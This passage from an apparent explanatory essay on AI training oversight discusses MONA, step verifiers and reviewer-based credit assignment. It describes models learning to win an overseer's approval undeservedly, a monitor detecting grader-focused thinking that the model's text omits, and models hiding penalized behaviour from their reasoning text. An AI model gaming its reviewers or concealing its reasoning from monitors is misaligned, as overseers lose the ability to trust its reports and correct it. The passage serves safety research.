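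MONA would not remove this problem, because it still rewards a step that wins the overseer's approval without deserving it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trick confined to one step is usually easier to detect than one spread over several.

Reading the chain of thought may not reveal this motive either. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which a monitor checked Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5 percent of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Training on a checker's verdict can also make reasoning text less informative, because a model may learn to keep doing what the checker penalizes but leave it out of the text.

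*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an untested proposal, tries to remove the incentive to please a reviewer. The final result determines the total reward, and the reviewer only decides which steps receive it, so fooling the reviewer can't increase the total. But the total still depends on the outcome, and training would still reinforce steps that merely look useful to the reviewer.

### Using the verifier only after training

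The simplest way to avoid this pressure is to keep the verifier out of training. If a controller uses the verifier only to accept, reject or rank steps while solving a problem, the verifier's verdicts never change the generator's weights. A developer can then use the verifier as an independent test of the generator.

Checking each step doesn't stop search from favoring steps that the verifier overrates. A generator that receives the reason for each rejection can also adjust its next attempt to pass the verifier's check. It may already have learned during earlier training to produce output that graders score highly.

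The separation between generator and verifier is also easy to lose. Guan and colleagues' rStar-Math trained its next generator on solutions that its verifier had helped select during search. Any developer who uses accepted solutions as training data does the same.

Another possible safeguard is to audit the controller's decisions. CoT²-Meta's controller follows fixed thresholds, so an auditor could use a log of its scores and actions to see exactly why it dropped or repaired a branch. The auditor could also look for wrong steps that the controller accepted, or for kinds of argument that the verifier regularly overrates. But the log would not show why the verifier scored a step 0.8 or why the generator wrote it, and someone would still need the expertise to judge the step.

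### Steps that nobody can judge

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to use AI on tasks without measurable outcomes, but verifiers are also hardest to test on those tasks. In mathematics, researchers can compare a verifier's verdicts with final answers or with experts' judgments of a proof. They can't yet check a step in a 30-year forecast against what happens, and experts who agree that the step is reasonable might all be wrong.

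Even on shorter projects, a reviewer may lack the context to judge a step. Suppose an agent has spent a week looking for a fault in a computer chip and asks to measure the voltage at one pin. A reviewer can confirm that the request is harmless and sensible, but might have to repeat much of the week's work to know that it is more useful than a thousand other sensible measurements. Training on quick reviews would favor requests that are easy to justify over those that find the fault.

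Shorter steps are easier to review and limit the damage that one bad step can do. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, as long as it is too small to cause unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, they can't say how small the step would have to be.

Requiring steps to make sense to an overseer also rules out good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rejected it. An overseer might also reject the opening line of the windmill proof because its purpose becomes clear only later, although a verifier that checked only correctness would accept it.

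The loss depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the approval were perfect. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore outperform people, but it generally earns less measured reward than unrestricted training. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered monitoring sufficient for the risks at the time.

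Forbidding steps that people don't understand is hardest to justify where a program can check the result conclusively. Lean's kernel can verify a proof that no person could read, so the restriction would give up discoveries for little extra safety, as long as people check the statement being proved. The restriction makes more sense for an agent that handles money or runs other software, where no program can certify that the result is what people wanted. MONA also removes only one incentive for bad behavior, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still pursue harmful plans for reasons it acquired elsewhere in its training.
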